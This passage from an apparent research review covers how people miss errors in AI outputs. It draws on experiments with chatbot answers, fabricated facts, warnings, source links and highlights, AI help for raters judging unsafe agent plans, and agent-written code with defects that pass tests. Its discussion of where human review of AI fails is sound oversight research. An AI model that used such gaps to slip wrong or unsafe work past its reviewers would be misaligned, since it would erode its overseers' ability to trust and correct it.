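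Whether reviewers catch an omission depends on what they already know. A lawyer who knows the precedent may notice at once that the draft lacks it, just as five physicians recognised the ketoacidosis, but a lawyer who doesn't know the precedent won't discover it by reading the draft, however carefully. A single detection rate for "lawyers" or "physicians" would hide this difference.

Tests of AI reviewers have used many more planted errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Seven errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions. Litvak did not measure false alarms. The experiment also had no human reviewers, but 100 errors in ten papers would test people far better than four errors in 18 messages.

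### Following a chatbot that is wrong

People who ask a chatbot a question sometimes get a wrong answer, and they have to decide whether to accept it even though nobody has asked them to review it. Experiments on this have had many more participants than the studies of clinicians. They usually include a group without AI, so researchers can tell how many errors people would have made anyway.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants, using questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the original test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the ball's price. Many people answer 10 cents, but adding up the prices shows that the total would then be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

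Participants could consult a chatbot as they worked, and did so on more than half of the questions. Hidden instructions made it answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly, so the results don't depend on how often it makes such mistakes on its own. The chatbot was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, according to Evidence Investor, a website for investors.

In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made participants more confident, even after errors. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

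The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports that participants accepted wrong answers 80% of the time. This is compatible with the 15-point drop, because some participants didn't consult the chatbot and others would have got the question wrong without it. The questions tempt people towards a particular wrong answer, so if the chatbot gave that answer, some participants who agreed with it may not have been deferring to it. The comparison with unaided participants better measures the harm the wrong advice did.

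These errors nevertheless take little effort to catch. Checking the price of the bat takes a few seconds and no outside source, whereas checking a drug dose may require a reference book. The result suggests that many people skip even a quick check when given a fluent answer.

### Questions that no amount of thought can answer

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked each participant six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer.

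The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, because a language model is likely to make up answers about them. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash from the company StepFun, got almost every question wrong. They also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to wrong answers, not how often people receive them.

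In the first experiment, participants could query the model live. In the next three, participants who asked for help saw an answer the model had produced earlier, and in the last, participants saw such an answer without asking. Some participants in the last three experiments earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for "I don't know".

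| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | Not measured | Not measured |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | Not measured | Not measured |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, with payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, with payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unrequested advice | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
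| 4, unrequested advice with payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the conditions without payment, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% when AI was available. The share of wrong answers rose sharply. In experiment 3 without payment, it went from 40% of all questions to 87%. Some of this increase came from people who would otherwise have said they didn't know, but the fall in correct answers means that others would have answered correctly without AI.

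Participants were more confident with AI than without it, even though they were less accurate. In experiment 2 without payment, their average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. A manager who tried to find errors by asking them how sure they were would be misled.

Copying the chatbot's answers may have been sensible delegation, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't have been, because the advice was usually wrong. Participants had no way of knowing that before they started. Someone who has found chatbots reliable on film trivia may reasonably copy the answer, especially in an online study with a base payment of 30 pence. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether people behave the same way when the advice is usually right. The experiments show overreliance, in that people readily accept wrong answers, but they don't show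 that people are foolish to do so.

People may also not realise how little they know. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) first tested 30 difficult questions, each with two possible answers, on 90 students without AI. The students answered 47% correctly, slightly worse than guessing, yet their average confidence was 64.3%. A reviewer in that position can't recognise a wrong answer from memory and may see no reason to look it up.

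### Payment and accountability

Payment made participants somewhat more careful with AI advice. They asked for it less often (4.53 times out of six in experiment 3, compared with 5.27 without payment) and gave more correct answers. In experiment 4, the share of correct answers doubled with payment, from 7% to 14%. The advice appeared automatically in that experiment, so more participants must have rejected it after seeing it.

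The improvement was small compared with the harm. In experiment 3, the average paid participant with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions under the payment rule, compared with 3 cents for those without AI. Anyone could have avoided a loss by answering "I don't know" to all six. The effect of payment on "I don't know" answers was similar in both groups, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted a smaller increase when AI was available. The effect of AI was much larger than that of payment.

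In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for each correct answer and gave them feedback after each question, something few reviewers get. Accuracy still fell when the chatbot was wrong.

Overreliance also fell in the previous section's maze experiments when correct answers earned more money, but participants there could always check an answer by tracing the route. For the film questions, participants had to remember the film or look elsewhere, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record who did. Their results therefore can't show whether payment made people check or only made them more suspicious.

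Responsibility may have a similar effect to money. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research from 2000 by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which holding people accountable for accuracy made them less likely to follow an automated aid when other evidence contradicted it. A doctor is accountable for a real patient, which is a far stronger motive than 10 cents, but she also has a full inbox. None of these experiments combined such a strong motive with a heavy workload.

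### Expertise, sources and the size of the error

Expertise helps, though experts still follow a lot of wrong advice. The clearest figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. With each mammogram they saw a suggested rating, which the researchers had made up but attributed to a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

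| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups did almost equally well, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would see little advantage in having an experienced radiologist. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced group resisted them more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

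The radiologists were rating images, and each wrong suggestion was a visible inaccuracy, so the experiment did not test omissions. The closest evidence on omissions is the fault-tree experiment, in which mechanics adjusted for missing categories more than students did, but still far too little. In both experiments, knowledge of the subject reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

Shaw and Nave found that participants were more likely to follow wrong answers if they trusted AI more, scored lower on reasoning ability, or enjoyed effortful thinking less. These are correlations, so they don't show that lowering someone's trust would improve their checking.

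Access to the source should help, but the figures for human reviewers don't come from experiments that tested the same errors with and without it. Readers can use a source to catch an inaccuracy that contradicts it, but they can catch an omission only if the source contains the missing fact and they recognise that it matters. In Biro's study, the message the physicians were answering included the child's symptoms, and 15 of the 20 still let the draft about a stomach bug through.

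Physicians in Biro's experiment were less likely to deal with the ketoacidosis error than with the typo, even though it was more serious, but one example of each is too little to establish a pattern. A serious error isn't necessarily easy to notice. Almost any doctor would find a draft that recommended 60 grams of paracetamol a day absurd, so it is less likely to reach the patient than one that recommended 6 grams.

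## Experiments with warnings, highlights and AI help

The physicians in Biro's experiment had no sign of which drafts to distrust. A clinic could provide warnings, ranging from a standing notice that AI drafts may contain mistakes to a second AI system that comments on each draft. Researchers have tested several kinds of warnings within this range. More specific warnings reduce the searching a reviewer has to do, but she may also rely on them, and they may miss the error.

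### General warnings

A general warning is the easiest flag to add, because whoever adds it needn't know where the errors are. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested one on 419 people from an online research panel. Each participant rated 18 answers to general-knowledge questions on a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Six answers were correct, six contained a subtle fabrication and six a glaring one. For example, the correct answer about the Sun's colour in space was white, the subtle fabrication was pale violet, and the glaring one was neon green, which space agencies had supposedly kept secret. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote all the answers.

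About half the participants saw this line with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle fabrications detected | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Glaring fabrications detected | 48.4% | 57.4% |
| Average rating of correct answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |

In the imaginary clinic described earlier, a warning raised detection and false alarms together and left sensitivity unchanged. In this experiment, the average rating of correct answers stayed the same, which suggests that participants became slightly better at telling true from false. If the false alarm rate also stayed the same, d' rose by about 0.2 for both kinds of fabrication. But the false alarm rate could have changed even though the average rating didn't, because some participants may have grown more suspicious of correct answers while others grew surer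 of them.

Warned participants still missed about two thirds of the subtle fabrications and more than two fifths of the glaring ones. Compared with unwarned participants, they clicked "dislike" on fabricated answers more often but were just as likely to "like" or share them.

The experiment's conditions also suited a warning. Two thirds of the answers were false, whereas most drafts in a doctor's inbox may be sound. Participants typically finished in about 16 minutes, so they had little time to get used to the warning, which never changed. Nahar and colleagues cite a review in which warning labels reduced belief in false news stories, and a study in which warnings also reduced trust in authentic ones.

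Newer models may write more convincing falsehoods. A second experiment in *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used answers from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, all current in August 2024. Participants who had no help rated these models' subtle fabrications 3.66 on average, compared with 3.29 for GPT-3.5's. The average rating rose from 2.56 to 3.01 for glaring fabrications and stayed at 3.98 for correct answers. The researchers had also changed their instructions to the models, so the newer models may not account for the whole difference.

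### Search results beside the answer

The second experiment mainly tested whether web search results help. The 560 participants each rated nine answers. One group saw only the answers, and another also saw the top three Google results for each question. A third group got a search bar with an editable query already typed in, and had to run the search themselves and upload a screenshot of what they found.

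| Average accuracy rating (1 to 5) | No results | Fixed results | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Subtle fabrications | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Glaring fabrications | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search made participants more doubtful of fabricated answers but not of correct ones. The gap between correct answers and subtle fabrications roughly doubled, from 0.32 points to 0.62 with fixed search results and 0.74 when participants ran their own searches.

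Only participants who searched for themselves became more confident in correct answers. This matters because reviewers have to approve sound drafts as well as stop bad ones. Nahar and colleagues suspect that people discount evidence an AI system offers for its own answer. Closer reading alone doesn't explain the difference, because it should also have exposed more fabrications but didn't.

About 91% of the search results in both groups contained at least one correct answer, but participants still rated the subtle fabrications at about 3.4, closer to accurate than to inaccurate.

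Seeing the results also lowered participants' overall rating of the model, to about 3.3 out of 5 compared with 3.55 in the group without results. Adding a useful checking tool may therefore make a company's customers like its product less.

### Sources, explanations and contradictions

Participants in the third group had no choice about searching, but most readers do. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested optional checking with 308 people. Each participant answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. A fictitious assistant called Theta answered each one, and half of its answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The links led to real pages that were relevant and mostly accurate.

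In the table below, rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit and rejecting a correct one as a false alarm. The hit and false-alarm rates in each column determine d' and c.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| Correct answers rejected | 32.8% | 21.8% | 26.6% | 20.1% |
| d' | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
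| c | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Minutes per question, wrong answers | 0.89 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.44 |
| Minutes per question, correct answers | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.30 |

The first two values of d' are negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to look more plausible than its correct ones. Explanations mainly raised c, meaning that participants accepted more of Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources raised d' by about half a unit and hardly changed c, meaning that participants got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With sources, they spent about 30 seconds more on each wrong answer.

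Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the sources' benefit on wrong answers, but it also led participants to accept more correct ones. Which design is better depends on how often the assistant is right. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and participants did slightly better with sources alone. If Theta had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have been correct on 77% of questions with sources and an explanation and on 71% with sources alone, but they would still have missed more of the errors with the explanation.

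Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When participants opened one, they spent about two minutes on the question instead of one and rejected 37% of wrong answers, compared with 24% when they left the links closed. Participants chose when to click, so they may have clicked when they already had doubts.

Links also affected people who didn't use them to check anything. Twenty-nine participants wrote that they had rejected an answer from Theta because it had no sources. Judging an answer by whether it has sources works poorly when a system invents references, and Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant links might make readers more trusting without helping them.

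Some wrong outputs contradict themselves, which can warn the reader of an error. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations did this. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted about 70% of the self-contradictory answers, though they rejected them more often (30.3%) than the other wrong answers with explanations (16.7%). The difference is based on only three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons.

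In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) deliberately showed some people contradictory answers to the same question. The 252 participants first said which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany.

The clearest measure of deference is how many people switched from a different answer to the one given in all or most of the passages.

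| | All passages agreed | Two passages against one |
|---|---|---|
| Started wrong, passages all or mostly right | 36 of 38 switched | 27 of 38 switched |
| Started right, passages all or mostly wrong | 18 of 19 switched | 11 of 16 switched |

When all the passages were wrong, 18 of the 19 people who had started with the right answer gave it up. When the passages disagreed, people were less willing to follow the majority, by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. The numbers are small, but contradictions seem to make people more cautious about accepting any answer more than they help them tell right answers from wrong ones. This is useful only where people trust the AI too much to begin with.

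Lee and colleagues also tested how well participants understood what they read. Average scores were similar whether the passages agreed or not. After they adjusted for differences such as the share of correct passages, contradictions improved comprehension for people who read two passages but not for those who read three. One participant who read three passages explained that Germany had come up twice, so some people may have counted how often an answer appeared instead of weighing what the passages said.

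### Marks on particular passages

Highlighting narrows the search for errors to particular phrases, for example by colouring the words the model is least certain about. Kim and colleagues, reviewing earlier studies, report that only some ways of showing uncertainty help people rely on a model appropriately.

Such highlights can only be as good as the model's estimates of its own uncertainty. A model that is confidently wrong about the 6 grams of paracetamol would leave the dose unmarked. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how well two models' stated confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. The score can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Anthropic's Sonnet scored 0.73 and Google's Gemini scored 0.68.

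Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Chat*, marked what was new instead of what was doubtful. In their text editor, InkSync, a language model suggests changes inside the document, and the writer accepts or dismisses each one. The editor has three tools against errors:

- Warn marks any suggestion that would add information that the draft doesn't contain.
- Verify offers search queries that the writer can use to check the new information.
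- Audit shows a second person all the AI-written text that is still in the finished document, so that they can label each piece as verified, incorrect or uncertain.

Thirty-five participants used InkSync to tailor sales emails about trips to Madagascar, Jordan or Malaysia. Half of the chatbot's replies followed hidden instructions to include subtle errors. Participants kept 23.4% of the inaccurate suggestions out of their emails without the Warn and Verify tools, and 43.5% with them. When another participant then audited the email, the writer and auditor together prevented or detected 73% of the errors. This would mean that the auditors caught roughly half of the errors the writers had missed.

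The average verification took 44 seconds, and 80% took less than a minute. Writers received about six suggestions per email and started about two verifications, so they left most suggestions unverified. Two verifications would have used about a quarter of the six minutes they had.

Laban and colleagues say that Warn and Verify almost doubled the share of inaccurate suggestions that participants dismissed. That is a large improvement, but "almost doubled" can make it sound larger than it is. The share they didn't dismiss fell by about a quarter, from 77% to 57%. If everyone did the unaided task first, practice may also explain some of the gain. The measure leaves out accurate suggestions, so it can't show whether the marks led people to reject more of those too.

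### Errors that the marks miss

InkSync relies on its own language model to label suggestions that contain new information. If the model fails to label one, the writer sees no warning. Any tool that marks some errors has this problem, and readers may assume that an unmarked passage is safe.

In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported that when some false news headlines carried a warning, readers considered the unmarked false ones more accurate than readers who saw no warnings did. They called this the implied truth effect. Software that failed to raise an alert had a similar effect in the prescribing study described earlier.

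Laban and colleagues counted marked and unmarked errors together, so their results don't reveal how writers treated the unmarked ones. A simple formula shows what would be at stake. If a tool marks a share f of the errors, and the reviewer acts on every mark and catches a share u of the unmarked errors, the total share caught is

f + (1 − f) × u

Suppose a doctor catches 30% of errors unaided, and a tool marks 25% of them. If she reads the unmarked text as carefully as before, the total caught rises to 47.5%. If the marks make her careless and she catches only 15% of the unmarked errors, the total is about 36%. The tool does harm only if her detection of unmarked errors falls below about 7%. The calculation assumes that the tool is no more likely to mark errors she would have caught anyway than errors she would have missed. If it marks mainly the obvious ones, the benefit is smaller.

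In Skitka's flight experiment, students with the automated aid were less vigilant but still did better overall, because the aid announced nearly every event. A tool that marks only a quarter of the errors is much less able to make up for lost vigilance.

Highlights can also change which errors people miss, and the total doesn't show this. If the clinic's software highlights the 6 grams, the doctor may correct the dose and feel she has dealt with the draft's problem. She would then be less likely to think of ibuprofen than if she had read the message without the highlight.

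### Whether readers want marks

Readers may prefer AI answers without marks showing which facts are true or false, even when the marks are accurate. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) showed people two versions of the same ChatGPT response and asked which they preferred. One version was plain, and the other had true facts in bold and underlined and false ones in grey and crossed out. Participants preferred the plain version in 223 of 370 choices (60%, though the abstract gives 61%).

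In a second experiment, participants knew they would have to judge whether a sentence from their chosen response was true, false or not a factual claim. If they answered wrongly, they had to wait 30 seconds. The preference for the plain version fell to 51%. This fits the cost-benefit account of checking, because the marks had become useful.

Participants commented that the plain version looked neater, so they may have disliked the heavy formatting more than the information. A small symbol in the margin might have worked better. In two further experiments, where formatting wasn't the issue, participants chose between a confident falsehood and a response in which ChatGPT said it might not know. They preferred the falsehood in almost 70% of choices, even though they had been told in the instructions that one response was false.

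In the second experiment, participants who chose the marked version judged the sentence correctly only 74% of the time, although the formatting showed the answer. Those who chose the plain version were right 70% of the time. They had seen the marked version before choosing and may have remembered it, but that doesn't explain why those who chose the marked version were wrong about a quarter of the time. Some participants may have rushed or misunderstood the marks.

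Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues point out that developers use people's preferences to train language models. If users prefer responses that hide uncertainty, training may make flags and admissions of ignorance rarer.

### AI assistants for reviewers

An AI assistant goes further than a mark by proposing what the reviewer's answer should be. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 items. The raters had to answer factual questions, decide whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, or judge whether a model was lying, among other tasks. Some items came with no help, and others with one of two kinds of assistance:

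- Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short argument for it.
- Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about, which the rater could change. It left the remaining questions to the rater.

At least three people rated each item in each condition, and the researchers used the most common answer. They then compared results on items that the model, working alone, had got right or wrong.

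| Share of items that raters got right | Unaided | With Sonnet | Unaided | With Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items that this model got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Items that this model got right | 76.3% | 83.6% | 77.8% | 89.3% |

The last row combines the published gains of 7.3 and 11.5 points with unaided rates derived from the study's other figures. The two unaided columns show the same raters' answers, split by each model's errors.

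AI help hardly changed raters' overall accuracy because large gains on items the AI got right and large losses on items it got wrong mostly cancelled out. Of every 1,000 items, Sonnet alone got 653 right and 347 wrong. With its help, raters got about 48 more of the 653 right and about 56 fewer of the 347, a net loss of eight. Gemini alone got 634 right and 366 wrong. With its help, raters got about 73 more of the 634 right and about 53 fewer of the 366, a net gain of 20.

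For a safeguard, those gains and losses don't matter equally, because raters can improve on the model's answers only where the model is wrong. A manager who tracked only overall accuracy would conclude that Gemini's assistance had improved review by two points, even though the share of Gemini's wrong answers that raters got right had fallen by two fifths.

If a rater's wrong answer on an item that the model got right counts as a false alarm, d' fell from 0.38 to 0.16 with Sonnet's candidates but stayed about the same with Gemini's smaller questions (0.41 and 0.46). Gemini's help seems mainly to have made raters more likely to agree with Gemini. These d' values are approximate, partly because a rater could reject a wrong answer and still choose another wrong one.

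The same pattern appeared when raters checked agents' plans, where a miss could be dangerous. Raters with AI help were more willing to approve plans, so their accuracy rose on safe plans but fell on detailed unsafe ones, from 89.7% unaided to 81.2% with Sonnet and 84.9% with Gemini.

Shi and colleagues had tried to prevent this kind of deference by hiding Sonnet's ranking and confidence, so that raters would judge the candidates on their merits. But when Sonnet's top-ranked candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another. Gemini was supposed to leave low-confidence parts for the raters to answer. On a dataset of questions about different cultures, it filled in 96% of the smaller questions and usually left nothing blank, so the raters mostly reviewed its answers.

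The researchers caution that these comparisons are observational, so they don't establish that the assistance caused the changes. Each kind of help came from a different model, so the effect of the help can't be separated from the effect of the model. The table defines "right" and "wrong" by the models' standalone answers, which weren't necessarily the advice that raters saw. On two datasets, the standalone models could search the web but the assistants couldn't.

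Results also varied widely around the averages. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, but Sonnet's candidates lowered it by 26 points on one set of factual questions. Large increases in the time raters took didn't consistently make them more accurate.

Unaided raters were valuable because they made different mistakes from the models. On 12.7% of all items, they were right and Sonnet was wrong, so choosing the correct answer whenever the two disagreed would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tried many automatic rules for making that choice, such as taking the more confident answer. Even the best rule for each setup was on average 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two sources for every item.

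One suggestion is to show reviewers the evidence without the AI's conclusion. In earlier work by Jain and colleagues, raters relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not the model's conclusion. Kim's experiment agrees with this, as participants rejected wrong answers most often when they had sources and no explanation. Another suggestion is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

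### Flags for missing information

None of these experiments planted an omission, so any conclusion about omissions is an inference. The closest test of a general warning is the fault-tree experiment, in which students were warned but still largely overlooked the missing causes. A notice that a draft "may leave out important information" might not work much better.

A highlight has to be attached to existing text. InkSync discards any suggestion that doesn't refer to wording already in the draft, so a suggestion to add the ibuprofen warning would have to be attached to a neighbouring sentence. InkSync can show one kind of omission, because it colours the words that a suggestion would delete. If the doctor had written the warning herself and the AI's revision dropped it, she would see the deletion. But when the AI writes the first draft, there is no earlier version to compare it with.

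Search results and sources could reveal an omission if they contain the missing fact. A page about warfarin and painkillers would probably mention ibuprofen, but a doctor who searches only for the maximum dose of paracetamol may never see that page. Verify has the same limitation because it bases its queries on information that a suggestion adds.

Showing the doctor a second draft might work better. If one reply about the sore knee mentions ibuprofen and the other doesn't, the doctor can see the difference and think about it. Research on omission neglect suggests that such a comparison could help. Lee and colleagues found that some pairs of ChatGPT responses gave the same main answer but differed in how many supporting details they included. However, they tested only pairs whose main answers contradicted each other, and two drafts from the same model may leave out the same thing.

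The most specific flag would name the missing fact, as Fox and colleagues' fact-list method does. That method misses most omissions, so its value to a doctor would depend on how carefully she still reads unflagged notes. An experiment would need to count the omissions she catches in flagged and unflagged notes separately.

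## Experiments with code and the work of AI agents

The drafts and answers in the experiments described so far took a minute or two to read. An AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, produces something larger, such as a working program, a finished data analysis or a filled shopping cart. The reviewer usually hasn't followed the steps, and there may be too much to check line by line. Developers also run automatic tests on code and take a pass as a sign that it works.

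Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents are harder to oversee than chatbots because they produce text and actions faster than anyone can read them, and because users have to approve so many steps that they stop paying attention. This is a position paper that relies on other people's research. One study it cites found that experienced developers assumed code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which are checks on individual parts of a program.

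*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to code. Developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Labelling the author as a human or an AI made no statistically supported difference. In a study of 28 people by Tang and colleagues, however, participants who knew that a language model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking.

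### Code that passes its tests

Dissanayake's experiment examined what people do when code has a silent defect, meaning that it passes a test but is still wrong. All 36 participants knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short tasks in two rounds of three, asking a coding agent to write one function per task. In each round, the agent delivered one correct function, one with a silent defect and one with a visible failure.

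Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could submit their work only after it passed the supplied checks, so in the visible-failure tasks they had to deal with the problem before moving on. The instructions warned them that these checks covered basic functionality and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

In the billing task, the function had to add up each member's charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's faulty version ignored refunds as well. Suppose a participant tried it on a few invented charges:

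| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| A charge of £40 | £40 | £40 |
| A charge of £40 and a cancelled charge of £25 | £40 | £40 |
| A charge of £40 and a refund of £40 | £0 | £40 |

Only the last test exposes the defect. A participant who ran the second test had thought about the requirements and tried a sensible case, but the result would have reassured them.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, although in 65 of the 71 attempts they did something beyond the compulsory checks. In 23 attempts, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In another 40, participants examined a particular risk, but in five of these it was not the one that mattered. One participant reported running some test cases as well as the supplied checks, and said that "when both passed, I assumed the solution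 was correct". Another noticed that the supplied example didn't cover one of the requirements, tested that requirement separately and found the defect.

More skilled programmers fixed a larger share of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 2 of their 12 (17%), intermediate programmers 39%, and advanced programmers 8 of their 14 (57%). This trend was statistically significant, but the exact percentages are unreliable because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

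### Defects that amount to an omission

The closest equivalent here to the missing ibuprofen warning is code that lacks a step the task required. All six silent defects broke a stated requirement, and three of them were omissions of this kind. In the other three, the code did something wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues don't sort the defects this way, and individual cases could be classified differently.

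| Task | Silent defect | Nearest kind | Fixed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Never subtracts refunds | Omission | 9 of 12 | 6.1 minutes |
| Waitlist | Keeps a member's first listed request without comparing times | Omission | 5 of 11 | 6.4 minutes |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first listed reading without comparing times | Omission | 4 of 12 | 7.9 minutes |
| Tags | Merges "HIIT" and "hiit", then separates them again when sorting | Inaccuracy | 6 of 12 | 10.1 minutes |
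| Attendance | Treats a member's check-in to a second class as a duplicate | Inaccuracy | 3 of 12 | 7.3 minutes |
| Conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | Inaccuracy | 1 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

On this reading, participants fixed 18 of 35 omissions (51%) and 10 of 36 inaccuracies (28%), the opposite of what omission blindness predicts. This is weak evidence, because there were only three tasks of each kind and the differences between tasks were large. For instance, the conflicts defect was a single wrong symbol ("less than or equal to" instead of "less than"), which may be hard to spot for reasons unrelated to whether it is an omission or an inaccuracy.

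Unlike the doctor, the participants also had a task brief that listed every requirement, and they could reopen it at any time. Anyone who checked the code against each requirement would have found that it didn't handle refunds. The fact lists that improved Fox's machine judges work in much the same way.

### Whether a failure keeps people alert

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but their checks more often led them to recognise the defect. Between the rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had turned out. One participant, who had felt sure of all three but failed a task, concluded that the questions might contain a trap. Few reviewers get such prompt feedback at work. Practice with the tasks may also explain part of the improvement.

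A visible failure might also be expected to make people more careful. Overall it didn't, since participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. The order of the tasks seemed to matter more:

- When the silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%).
- When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9.1%).

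Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly makes people more alert and that a single success undoes this. The difference between the groups remained significant after they adjusted for task difficulty. But only six people had a correct task in between, and they were different people from the 12 in the other group, so a few weak programmers could have produced much of the difference.

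The 9.1% is also suspiciously low. If participants' alertness had only worn off, they should have gone back to fixing about 39% of defects, as they did before any visible failure. A fall to 9% would mean that a failure followed by a success leaves people less careful than they were at the start. That is possible, but with only 11 attempts, chance seems at least as likely an explanation. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

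### Confidence and time as signs of a missed defect

In this experiment, a team that couldn't recheck everything would have gained little by rechecking only the work its reviewers were unsure about. Participants rated their confidence four or five out of five after 79% of the attempts that left the defect in place, so rechecking only work rated three or below would have missed at least 34 of the 43 defects. Average confidence fell only slightly after the first round's results, from 4.17 to 4.09.

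Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The ratings worked best for comparing one person's tasks with each other. Among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed another, the average rating was 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed. However, participants gave the ratings after the task, so finding a defect may have made them feel they had checked more thoroughly.

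The researchers also recorded eye movements, heart rate and typing. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish successful attempts from failures, but typing did. Participants who fixed the defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. The successful participants may have been reading the code or thinking, but a manager who judged effort by visible activity would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

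Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on attempts in which they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. The longer time includes repairing and retesting the code, so someone who spotted the defect at once would still have taken longer than someone who never saw it. The difference therefore doesn't show that another five minutes would have caught the missed defects. Comparing average times across tasks also gives no evidence that more time leads to more detection. Participants fixed the billing defect most often, though they spent the least time on that task. The conflicts task took them longer, and only one participant fixed its defect.

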